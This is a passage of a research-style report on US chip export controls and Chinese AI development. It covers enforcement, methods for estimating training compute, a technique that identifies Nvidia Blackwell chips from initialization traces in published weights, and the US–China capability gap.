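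Moonshot's warning implies that its releases would take about twice as long if it lost its overseas access, which may not have happened. This is one of the few estimates of delay from a developer that relies on restricted chips. Z.ai's delay is harder to attribute to the rule because it emerged within days, while existing providers had three months to get a licence. Providers may have cut off Chinese customers early, or the model may already have been late.

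The largest companies are moving money to domestic chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but was considering spending up to half of its Nvidia purchase and rental budget with Chinese suppliers instead, according to The Straits Times. Alibaba and ByteDance were also shifting part of their budgets. These changes are consistent with the view that the controls redirect Chinese demand.

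But the same sources said domestic factories could not keep up with demand, and three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. If the factories are already at capacity, the extra money will mostly raise prices or lengthen waiting lists, at least at first.

The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. Officials presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, and the rule removed two ways for factories to show this for Chinese designers' chips, according to The National Law Review. Reuters reported that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese companies and was steering those companies towards much older processes. Companies that lose access to foreign factories will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity, so some of the domestic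 chips that Tencent and others want to buy instead of Nvidia's may never be made.

### Enforcement so far

Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List is the clearest enforcement step since the rule came out. The listing restricts new purchases but doesn't remove the chips Megaspeed already has. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those records could help officials find missing chips, though officials can't identify the customer from power use alone.

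Nobody seems to have reported a decision on a licence for remote access. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says it is unclear which factors officials will weigh, or what happens to a data centre that applies but has no licence when the 90 days end. Under the rule, data centres that carry on without a licence risk "future export restrictions". That could hurt a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it may not deter one content with the chips it has.

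## How training compute is inferred from disclosures, and where the inference fails

Developers rarely publish enough to show which chips they used for a particular model, and counts of the chips in China do not show this either. Analysts therefore rely on GPU-hours, the size of the model and its training data, the developer's stock of chips or its spending, and traces that the hardware leaves in the published weights (the model's parameters). These traces are the newest kind of evidence and the only kind that can identify a chip the developer has not named.

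| Evidence | What an analyst also needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published GPU-hours | Chip type and utilization | Experiments, failed runs, hours on other chips |
| Parameters and tokens | Nothing more for a rough total | Post-training, repeated work, the type of chip |
| Fleet size or spending | Time, utilization, prices, the share of chips in the run | Chips that sit idle or serve users |
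| Traces in the weights | Starting values that training left unchanged | Where training ran, and on how many chips |

Epoch AI keeps a public database of training-compute estimates. It calculates compute either from a model's size and the amount of training data, or by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak rate per chip and the utilization. It grades each estimate as confident, likely or speculative. According to its documentation, these grades mean 90 per cent confidence that the true figure is within a factor of about three, ten or thirty of the estimate, respectively.

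Analysts express the uncertainty as a factor because they estimate compute by multiplying inputs. If the token count could be off by a factor of 2 and the active parameter count by a factor of 1.5, the compute estimate could be off by a factor of 3. Unrelated errors often partly cancel, though, so a combined factor of about 2.2 is a fairer range.

### Published GPU-hours

Rearranging the run-time formula converts GPU-hours to compute:

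compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilization

Outsiders could check DeepSeek-V3's reported GPU-hours because DeepSeek also published the chip model, the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. With only the chip and the GPU-hours, they would have had to assume a utilization percentage, and they could easily have applied it to the wrong peak rate. At 35 per cent of the H800's BF16 peak, V3's pre-training comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same percentage of the FP8 peak gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is twice the right answer, even though DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in FP8.

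Chip-hours give only a very rough estimate of training compute unless the chip type is also known. Five million chip-hours would amount to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s running as fast as DeepSeek's, but only 1.0 × 10²⁴ on Ascend 910Bs at the speed Huawei reached with *Pangu Ultra MoE*. On Nvidia B200s at 35 per cent utilization, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁵, about 14 times the Ascend figure.

A mixed fleet adds the problem of how the hours divide between chips. If an analyst knows both the total compute and the total hours, two equations give the split in principle:

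H800 hours + 910C hours = total hours

(H800 hours × H800 rate) + (910C hours × 910C rate) = total compute

Suppose DeepSeek had reported that V4-Pro's pre-training, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, used nine million chip-hours on a mixture of H800s and Ascend 910Cs. If the H800s ran at 350 trillion operations per second, the 910Cs would account for 31 per cent of the hours at 25 per cent utilization, 41 per cent at 30 per cent utilization, and 55 per cent at the 34 per cent utilization that the Shenzhen engineers reached. All three utilizations are plausible, so even the total number of hours would not be enough to determine which kind of chip accounted for most of them.

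Reported chip-hours can also be ambiguous, because a developer that counts a 910C's two processors separately reports twice as many hours as one that counts the 910C as a single chip. Hours spent on reinforcement learning can lead to an overestimate of compute, because a chip generating answers does far less arithmetic per hour than one in pre-training.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million leaves out

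DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each is a reasonable estimate of the cost of one successful run, but it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent on the work that made that run possible.

The earlier experiments are probably the largest omission. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that the final run for a new model uses a fifth or less of the project's compute. If that holds for V3, the whole project took at least 14 million GPU-hours, worth at least $28 million at the same price. That would have kept the 2,048 H800s busy for more than nine months, though DeepSeek may have run some of the experiments on its older A100s. The figure also probably excludes failed runs and time lost to faults.

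The V3 figure includes only 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly from answers written by one of its R1 models, and 5,000 hours are too few to cover building that model. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek put the additional training of R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, but that excludes the cost of V3's base model, from which R1 was built. Either figure alone therefore understates what it cost to develop the model.

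Synthetic data raises the same accounting problem. When a developer trains a model on text generated by its predecessor, the new model's training compute includes processing that text but often omits the compute used to generate it, including any outputs the developer discarded.

DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* paper that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not added them on purpose. A model that learns from such text benefits from OpenAI's compute, which estimates of DeepSeek's own compute don't include. American compute can therefore improve a Chinese model without any chip being exported to China. Estimating the benefit in FLOP would require knowing how much of this text there was and how much the model would have learned from other data instead.

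### Parameters times tokens

Estimating compute from active parameters and tokens avoids most of these problems with hours, because the calculation doesn't depend on the chip. For V4-Pro the inputs are unusually good, because DeepSeek published both. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* rounds the 33 trillion tokens to "more than 32T", but using 32 trillion would lower the estimate by only 3 per cent, from 9.7 × 10²⁴ to 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

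Using total parameters instead of active ones causes a much larger error. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, which would give an estimate of 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times too high. In some models, the number of active parameters also varies from token to token. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 uses between 33 and 56 billion, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, so its compute estimate depends on the average of 48 billion being right.

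The formula also ignores attention, which added about 13 per cent to the count for V3. The correction can be much larger for long texts, and it differs between models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that when the text is a million tokens long, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations as its predecessor, V3.2, to generate each token. The formula would give V4-Pro the higher count because it has more active parameters. Developers do most pre-training on much shorter texts, so the error in V4-Pro's training total is probably modest.

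A more serious gap is that the 9.7 × 10²⁴ figure excludes post-training, which was a larger job for V4 than for V3. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model generates answers and is trained to match the probabilities the specialists assign to each token. The specialists therefore have to process the student's answers as well, which adds about two operations per active parameter for every token each specialist processes.

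V4-Flash shows how much it can matter to leave out post-training. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek released a new version with the same size and architecture as April's preview but more post-training. The company says it substantially outperforms the V4-Pro preview on several coding and agent benchmarks, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. An estimate based on pre-training alone would still put V4-Flash at only about a quarter of V4-Pro's compute. Developers can also move post-training to Ascend chips more easily than other work, so estimates based on parameters and tokens tend to leave out the part of a project where domestic accelerators help most.

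### One total that fits three fleets

Even a good estimate of V4-Pro's compute does not identify the hardware used to train it. The table shows how long three quite different fleets would have needed for its pre-training. The times are based on H800s running at about the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, 910Cs at 30 per cent utilization and Blackwells at 35 per cent of the B200's BF16 peak.

| Fleet | Useful operations per second per chip | Time for V4-Pro | What it would suggest about the controls |
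|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | 350 trillion | 157 days | Chips bought before the 2023 ban remain useful |
| 16,000 Ascend 910Cs | 226 trillion | 31 days | Domestic chips can replace restricted GPUs |
| 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells | 788 trillion | 57 to 71 days | Developers can still reach restricted GPUs |

DeepSeek released V4 sixteen months after V3, so even the slowest of these runs would have fitted in that time. Runs that mixed chips would have fitted too. For example, a perfectly balanced run on 1,024 H800s and 8,000 910Cs would have taken 52 days.

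Knowing how long the run took would considerably narrow down which hardware was used, and also knowing the number of chips would nearly settle it. DeepSeek published both figures for V3 but neither for V4. It could have commercial reasons for withholding them, but a developer would also have a reason to omit hardware it was not supposed to have. Chinese officials encourage the use of domestic chips, which gives developers a reason to publicize runs that used them. The hardware that developers disclose is therefore unlikely to be a representative sample of what they use.

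### Kimi K3's missing token count

Moonshot AI has not said how many tokens it used to train Kimi K3. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by assuming 35 trillion tokens, the figure for LongCat-2.0, so their estimate is reliable only if K3 used a similar number. With the same token count and K3's 104 billion active parameters, the standard formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens) gives slightly less, 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

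| Assumed tokens | Why someone might assume it | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Moonshot used this many for Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 33 trillion | DeepSeek used this many for V4-Pro | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 35 trillion | Meituan used this many for LongCat-2.0 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 trillion | An illustrative high figure | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

K3 could thus have taken about as much compute as V4-Pro or three times as much. This matters for the argument about the controls because it affects whether Moonshot was catching up with the largest runs, whose compute McGuire has growing 4.2-fold a year. Moonshot released K3 a year after K2. If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, it used 3.2 times as much compute as K2, and Moonshot was falling behind. If it was trained on 35 trillion, it used more than seven times as much, and Moonshot was catching up. Matching McGuire's growth rate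 would have taken about 20 trillion tokens, and Moonshot has published nothing that shows whether K3 used more or fewer.

Estimates of the number of chips are uncertain for the same reason. If K3 was trained on 35 trillion tokens, it would have needed roughly 3,500 to 5,300 B200s running for two to three months at 35 per cent utilization. Unemployment Labs, the research group that examined the model's weights, has a best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000. It may have assumed fewer tokens or a faster rate per chip.

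The group also seems to have revised its numbers soon after publication. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives 4,500 chips for K3 and about 12,000 for five models together, while the group's current best estimates for the same five total roughly 8,000. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the researchers are not confident in the counts.

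### Fleet size and spending

A developer's stock of chips sets an upper limit on its training compute. If the 16,000 Huawei accelerators that DeepSeek has apparently been allotted were 910Cs running at 30 per cent utilization, they could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough to pre-train V4-Pro nearly twelve times. The compute available for training is far lower, because the same chips also have to serve DeepSeek's users.

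Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that DeepSeek's paid services process 3 to 10 trillion input and output tokens a day. They think 16,000 Ascend chips in realistic conditions could handle 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the traffic went to V4-Flash, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if it all went to V4-Pro. Serving users could therefore take less than a fifth of the fleet or more than all of it, so an estimate of training compute from fleet size alone would be close to guesswork.

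Spending is harder still to interpret, because the cost of a run depends on the accounting method. Unemployment Labs prices a Blackwell GPU at about $70,000, based on a Wall Street Journal report that some 36,000 of them for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the 2,000 to 2,500 chips in its estimate for V4-Pro would cost $140 million to $175 million. But if the chips last four years and the run takes two months, the run's share of that cost is $6 million to $7 million. DeepSeek used something closer to the second method to arrive at $5.6 million for V3.

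Estimating compute from a budget has its own problems. The 20 billion (presumably yuan) that Liang apparently hoped to spend on chips in a year would buy about 40,000 Blackwells at $70,000 each, but DeepSeek can't legally import them, and smuggled chips or scarce Ascends may sell at quite different prices. This method becomes less reliable as export controls tighten, because the controls weaken the link between what a developer spends and the computing power it gets.

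### Traces in the published weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, published a way to identify chips from a model's weights. He found that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contain patterns that match Nvidia's restricted Blackwell generation. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H200.

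#### How a chip leaves a pattern

Before training starts, software fills the model's parameters with random-looking numbers. PyTorch, the most common training framework, produces them with the Philox algorithm. The sequence depends on a starting number, called the seed, so anyone who uses the same seed gets the same sequence.

A GPU fills in the numbers with many workers at once, and their number depends on how many small parallel processors the chip has. Each worker writes one number, then skips ahead by the total number of workers and writes its next. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* relays a simplified example from DePue, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but the same numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are only 40 workers. The H800 has 132 of these processors, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200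 and GB300 have 152, so one seed produces a different arrangement on each group of chips.

Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some survive. A model's vocabulary usually includes reserved symbols that never appear in the training text, and training may never update the row of parameters for such a symbol. Other parameters change but keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

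#### The search and the tests

DePue did not know the seeds, so he searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested the best candidates on weights he had kept out of the search.

With so many attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by luck. The strength of a match is usually measured in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds random variation. For N random attempts, the best score should be roughly √(2 ln N), which is 7.7 for six trillion, close to the figure of about 8 that Unemployment Labs gives. The strongest result for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 sigma, so luck is not a plausible explanation. If the findings are wrong, it is more likely because some other hardware or software produces the same arrangement.

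DePue also ran the initialization on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. iXBT reports that another 16 rows were highly correlated and that training had partly changed the remaining eight. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values he tested from DeepSeek-V3. Kasanmascheff reports that neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. When the seed was changed by one, the values no longer matched. DeepSeek had used the same seed for both models, so the main difference between the two cases was the chip's layout. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

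Another check used 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The method agreed with the developer every time, including for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, for which it inferred a chip with 152 processors. Even in a random sample, 24 correct results would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent, and these models are not a random sample. The Blackwell models among them are the most informative about the disputed cases.

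AMD's MI300X is the only alternative DePue identified. It has 304 processors, but an operator can switch some off. With 148 or 152 active, DePue got the same arrangements as on Blackwell. He could exclude the MI300X for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some values differently. Of the 377 surviving values on which the two makes differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The MI300X remains possible for the other five models, though a developer would have had to buy another restricted chip and switch off half its processors for no apparent reason.

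The table gives each model's layout and the group's estimate of the number of chips. For this estimate, the group assumed that the chips that created the weights also did the training.

| Model | Released | Matching Nvidia chips | Estimated GPUs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
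| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | none given | none given |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so the six models perhaps come from five pre-training runs. DeepSeek's two models match different layouts, which suggests that the company had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system.

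#### From creating the weights to training them

The pattern shows which kind of chip created the starting weights, but not which kind then trained them. Creating the weights is normally the first step of the training program and takes very little time, so a developer would need a reason to create them on one kind of chip and train them on another. For most developers, the kind of chip that created the weights probably also did most of the pre-training.

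The inference is weaker for developers with mixed fleets, because they have reasons to move a training job between clusters. Ant Group apparently did this with Ling-Plus. It could also have started Ling-3.1-flash on Blackwells and continued elsewhere, and the weights would not show the move.

A pattern can also carry over when a new model is trained from an existing model's weights. The Shenzhen engineers further trained V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, but they started from DeepSeek's weights, so their model probably still carries the Blackwell pattern.

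Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code date from the company's Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, goes further and writes that most of the models were trained on a mix of Hopper and Blackwell, citing K2.7-Code as an example. But Moonshot most likely added a new component to an old model, which is much easier than running one job on both generations at once.

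#### Location and legality

A model's weights don't show where its training chips were located, but US officials and the press have alleged several ways that Chinese developers gained access to restricted chips. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported the claim as a combination of purchases and rented time on foreign clouds. DePue later found a layout in K3 that matches the GB200 or GB300, which is consistent with the claim. For DeepSeek, a US official pointed to a possible cluster in Inner Mongolia, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha (2026).

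Nobody has reported a licence to import Blackwells into China, but renting them abroad was still mostly legal when the companies released the models in the table. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre, so K3 might be evidence of smuggling, legal rental or both.

#### Replications and replies

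Outside confirmation is limited so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results, but he does not name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Soha cites a 14 November analysis that found that the public code covered five sets of weights, but not V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. According to Kasanmascheff, DePue offers reviewers the scripts and test outputs on request.

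The lack of replication is less worrying than it would be for most experiments, because anyone who can rent a B300 for an afternoon could easily expose a false claim about V4-Flash. The weights are public, PyTorch is free, and it is easy to tell whether a result matches bit for bit. No detailed technical rebuttal seems to have appeared.

The Vanguard found no comment from any of the four developers in the coverage it reviewed. A reply later attributed to DeepSeek, that V4's hardware was H800s and Ascend 910Cs, is unconfirmed and hard to reconcile with an exact match on a B300. It could be true if DeepSeek created the starting weights on Blackwells and did all the training on other chips, but the company would still have had access to Blackwells. Nvidia has called reports of smuggling "far-fetched", according to Mahadik, though that was before the findings came out and before Huang's Senate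 testimony.

Developers could easily defeat the method in future, for example by overwriting the unused rows before they publish a model. DePue found no pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could mean that DeepSeek overwrote the rows, that it used different software or that training changed too many of the values. The absence of an Nvidia pattern is therefore weak evidence that a developer used domestic chips. DePue also found no pattern in LongCat-2.0, but this only slightly strengthens Meituan's own account.

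#### Developers whose models still match Hopper

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper, Nvidia's 2022 chip generation. This is roughly what one would expect if the controls were keeping newer chips scarce in China, with some developers getting access to Blackwells and others using older hardware. But H800s, H100s and H200s all leave the same pattern, so it cannot be used to distinguish chips bought legally before October 2023 from smuggled or rented ones.

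The method also works only on models with public weights, so it provides no information about any private models that Alibaba or ByteDance trained in overseas data centres. The Hopper result for Alibaba applies only to its public models, and the company may train other models on its best chips.

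## Whether the capability gap shows an effect of the controls

By most measures, the best Chinese models of 2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones, although Chinese developers probably used far less training compute. If the controls slow training, Chinese training runs should grow more slowly than American ones, Chinese models should fall further behind, and Chinese developers should be rationing their chips. There is fairly good evidence of slower growth and some evidence of rationing. The capability gap has not clearly widened, but so many other things affect it that it is a poor measure of the controls' effect.

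### Training compute

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 125.8 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
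| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | China | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

The size of the compute gap depends heavily on which companies are compared. xAI's Grok 3 took about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but GPT-5 took only about four times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The GPT-5 comparison rests on two speculative estimates, each of which could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

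Epoch AI lists the compute of most leading American models of 2025 as unknown, and there seem to be no public compute estimates for the closed American models of 2026. Large Chinese runs may also be missing from its data. Epoch says its coverage may be worse for China, and it finds undisclosed large runs partly by looking for high benchmark scores, so it could overlook a large run that produced a mediocre model.

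The best-documented Chinese runs are small by American standards. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each used about half the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than three years before LongCat-2.0.

Chinese training runs also seem to be growing more slowly. The compute used in DeepSeek's largest pre-training run grew 2.9-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, or about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Moonshot may have matched that rate between Kimi K2 and K3, but outsiders can't tell without K3's token count.

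A gap in compute can be converted into time by asking how long the frontier takes to grow by the same factor:

months behind = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(5)

GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which puts Moonshot's model roughly 20 months behind in compute. It was only about seven months behind in capability, because the first American model to exceed its score was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot apparently made up for about a year of missing compute in other ways. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is too uncertain for the exact number to be reliable, but comparing K2 Thinking with Grok 4 would give an even larger difference.

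More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. If Epoch's estimates are right, Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5 but scored lower.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on Epoch's index by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The series starts after the first controls in October 2022, so it has no baseline from before them.

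Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose parameters the developer publishes) have been four months behind the best closed models on average. Chinese developers made several of the strongest open-weight models, so this figure is also a rough guide to the gap between China and the US.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI estimated a lag of about six months by comparing GLM-5.2, released in June, with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind.

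The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. These figures seem to come from cyber tasks, though NDTV presents them as general.

#### What the months measure

CAISI combines benchmarks with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, then finds the values that best fit the results under this formula:

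probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI estimates the lag in months by finding the earlier American model with a similar score.

The size of the gap depends a lot on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4-Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. In CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, at 96 per cent each, and came fairly close on graduate-level science questions. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78.

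Private tests are better evidence of general ability because developers cannot train on them or choose which ones to report. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and outsiders cannot check PortBench.

The lag in months can also shrink while the capability gap stays about the same. In December 2025, the best American model in Epoch's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was 8.7 points ahead of the best Chinese one, whose score American developers had passed about eight months earlier. In 2026, the average gap between closed and open models was still eight points, but the lag was only four months. American models were improving faster, so they gained the same number of points in fewer months, and Chinese developers had probably not come much closer in capability.

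#### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the strongest claims that the gap had closed. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, placed it third in the world in July 2026. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The lag is smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one, so estimates made just after a big release tend to understate it.

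K3 was also weaker than the best American models in independent tests of hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It took full control of the target in none of the 41 exploit-writing tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the best American models. This was a preliminary test of one skill, and UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate an overall lag.

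The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall and noted that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 is evidence that Chinese models kept improving at their usual rate, not that they are catching up, and the Blackwell chips Moonshot apparently used did not lift K3 above the trend.

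### Signs of rationing

DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro at full throughput. The admission is unusually direct evidence of rationing, because developers have little to gain from telling customers about a shortage. The company also attributed the model's price to the shortage.

The price was still low by American standards. CAISI lists V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. A company short of chips would normally raise its price until demand fell to what it could serve. DeepSeek seems to have also limited how much service it provided, perhaps to keep users.

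Access to Kimi K3 was also "spotty" just after its release, according to thezvi. But developers in any country often can't serve everyone who wants to use a popular new model, so spotty access at launch is weak evidence about the effect of export controls.

Limits on users may even protect training, so the models companies train are more relevant evidence. The best evidence of this kind comes from late 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. It instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources.

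A developer short of chips might well improve an existing model before pre-training a larger one, since the improvement takes much less compute. But Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, so it may have released the smaller model first for reasons other than a chip shortage. One of Reuters's sources also blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on new American safeguards against distillation.

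Moonshot's exposure to a chip shortage is clearer. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company prioritizes overseas computing providers and that capacity in China could not replace them. In November it reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, and another person said it was looking for computing power in Europe. These accounts concern future runs, so they are weak evidence of how much the earlier rules slowed the models already released.

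### How Chinese developers stay close with fewer chips

A small lag does not show that the controls have failed, because Chinese developers can reach a given capability with less compute than it took the Americans who reached it first.

#### Learning from American models

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be nearly one trillion tokens. That is about 3 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, but it would be a very large amount for post-training.

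Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the US government to act against distillation, but OpenAI has made the same accusation against people associated with Moonshot. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on such extraction.

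Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Both could contribute, because distillation is most useful in post-training, while a better architecture makes pre-training more efficient. thezvi thought K3's post-training was closer to the frontier than its pre-training, as one would expect from a developer that can train on other models' answers but cannot get enough chips.

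Distillation also helps explain why the lag has stayed stable. A developer that trains on the leader's outputs improves whenever the leader does, but usually only after the leader releases a model. The controls could therefore have made Chinese developers far more dependent on American models without lengthening the lag much.

#### Repeating what others have found

A developer that follows others also spends less than one that leads. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest went to finding out what works. A company that can learn this from a published paper, a competitor's product or a newly hired engineer avoids part of that cost.

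Chinese developers benefit from each other in the same way. DeepSeek publishes its models and describes its methods in detail, so other Chinese companies don't have to repeat all of its experiments.

More efficient algorithms also help. Moonshot says its architectural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. But American companies can adopt published methods too, and Epoch AI points out that if both sides benefit equally from a trick, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap." Epoch thinks a compute shortage may push developers towards riskier ideas that save a lot of compute, but that the companies with the most compute have efficiency advantages of their own.

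#### Using restricted chips anyway

If Unemployment Labs is right about the traces in the weights of DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's K3, both companies used Blackwells for these models, so the models' small lag doesn't show what the companies could have done without restricted chips.

However, the developers with the newest chips have not clearly done better. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six, even though the newest Z.ai models that Unemployment Labs could read carry traces of the older Hopper generation. With only two companies to compare, the difference could easily be due to chance or skill, but it is some reason to doubt that access to Blackwells was decisive.

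#### An effect too small to see

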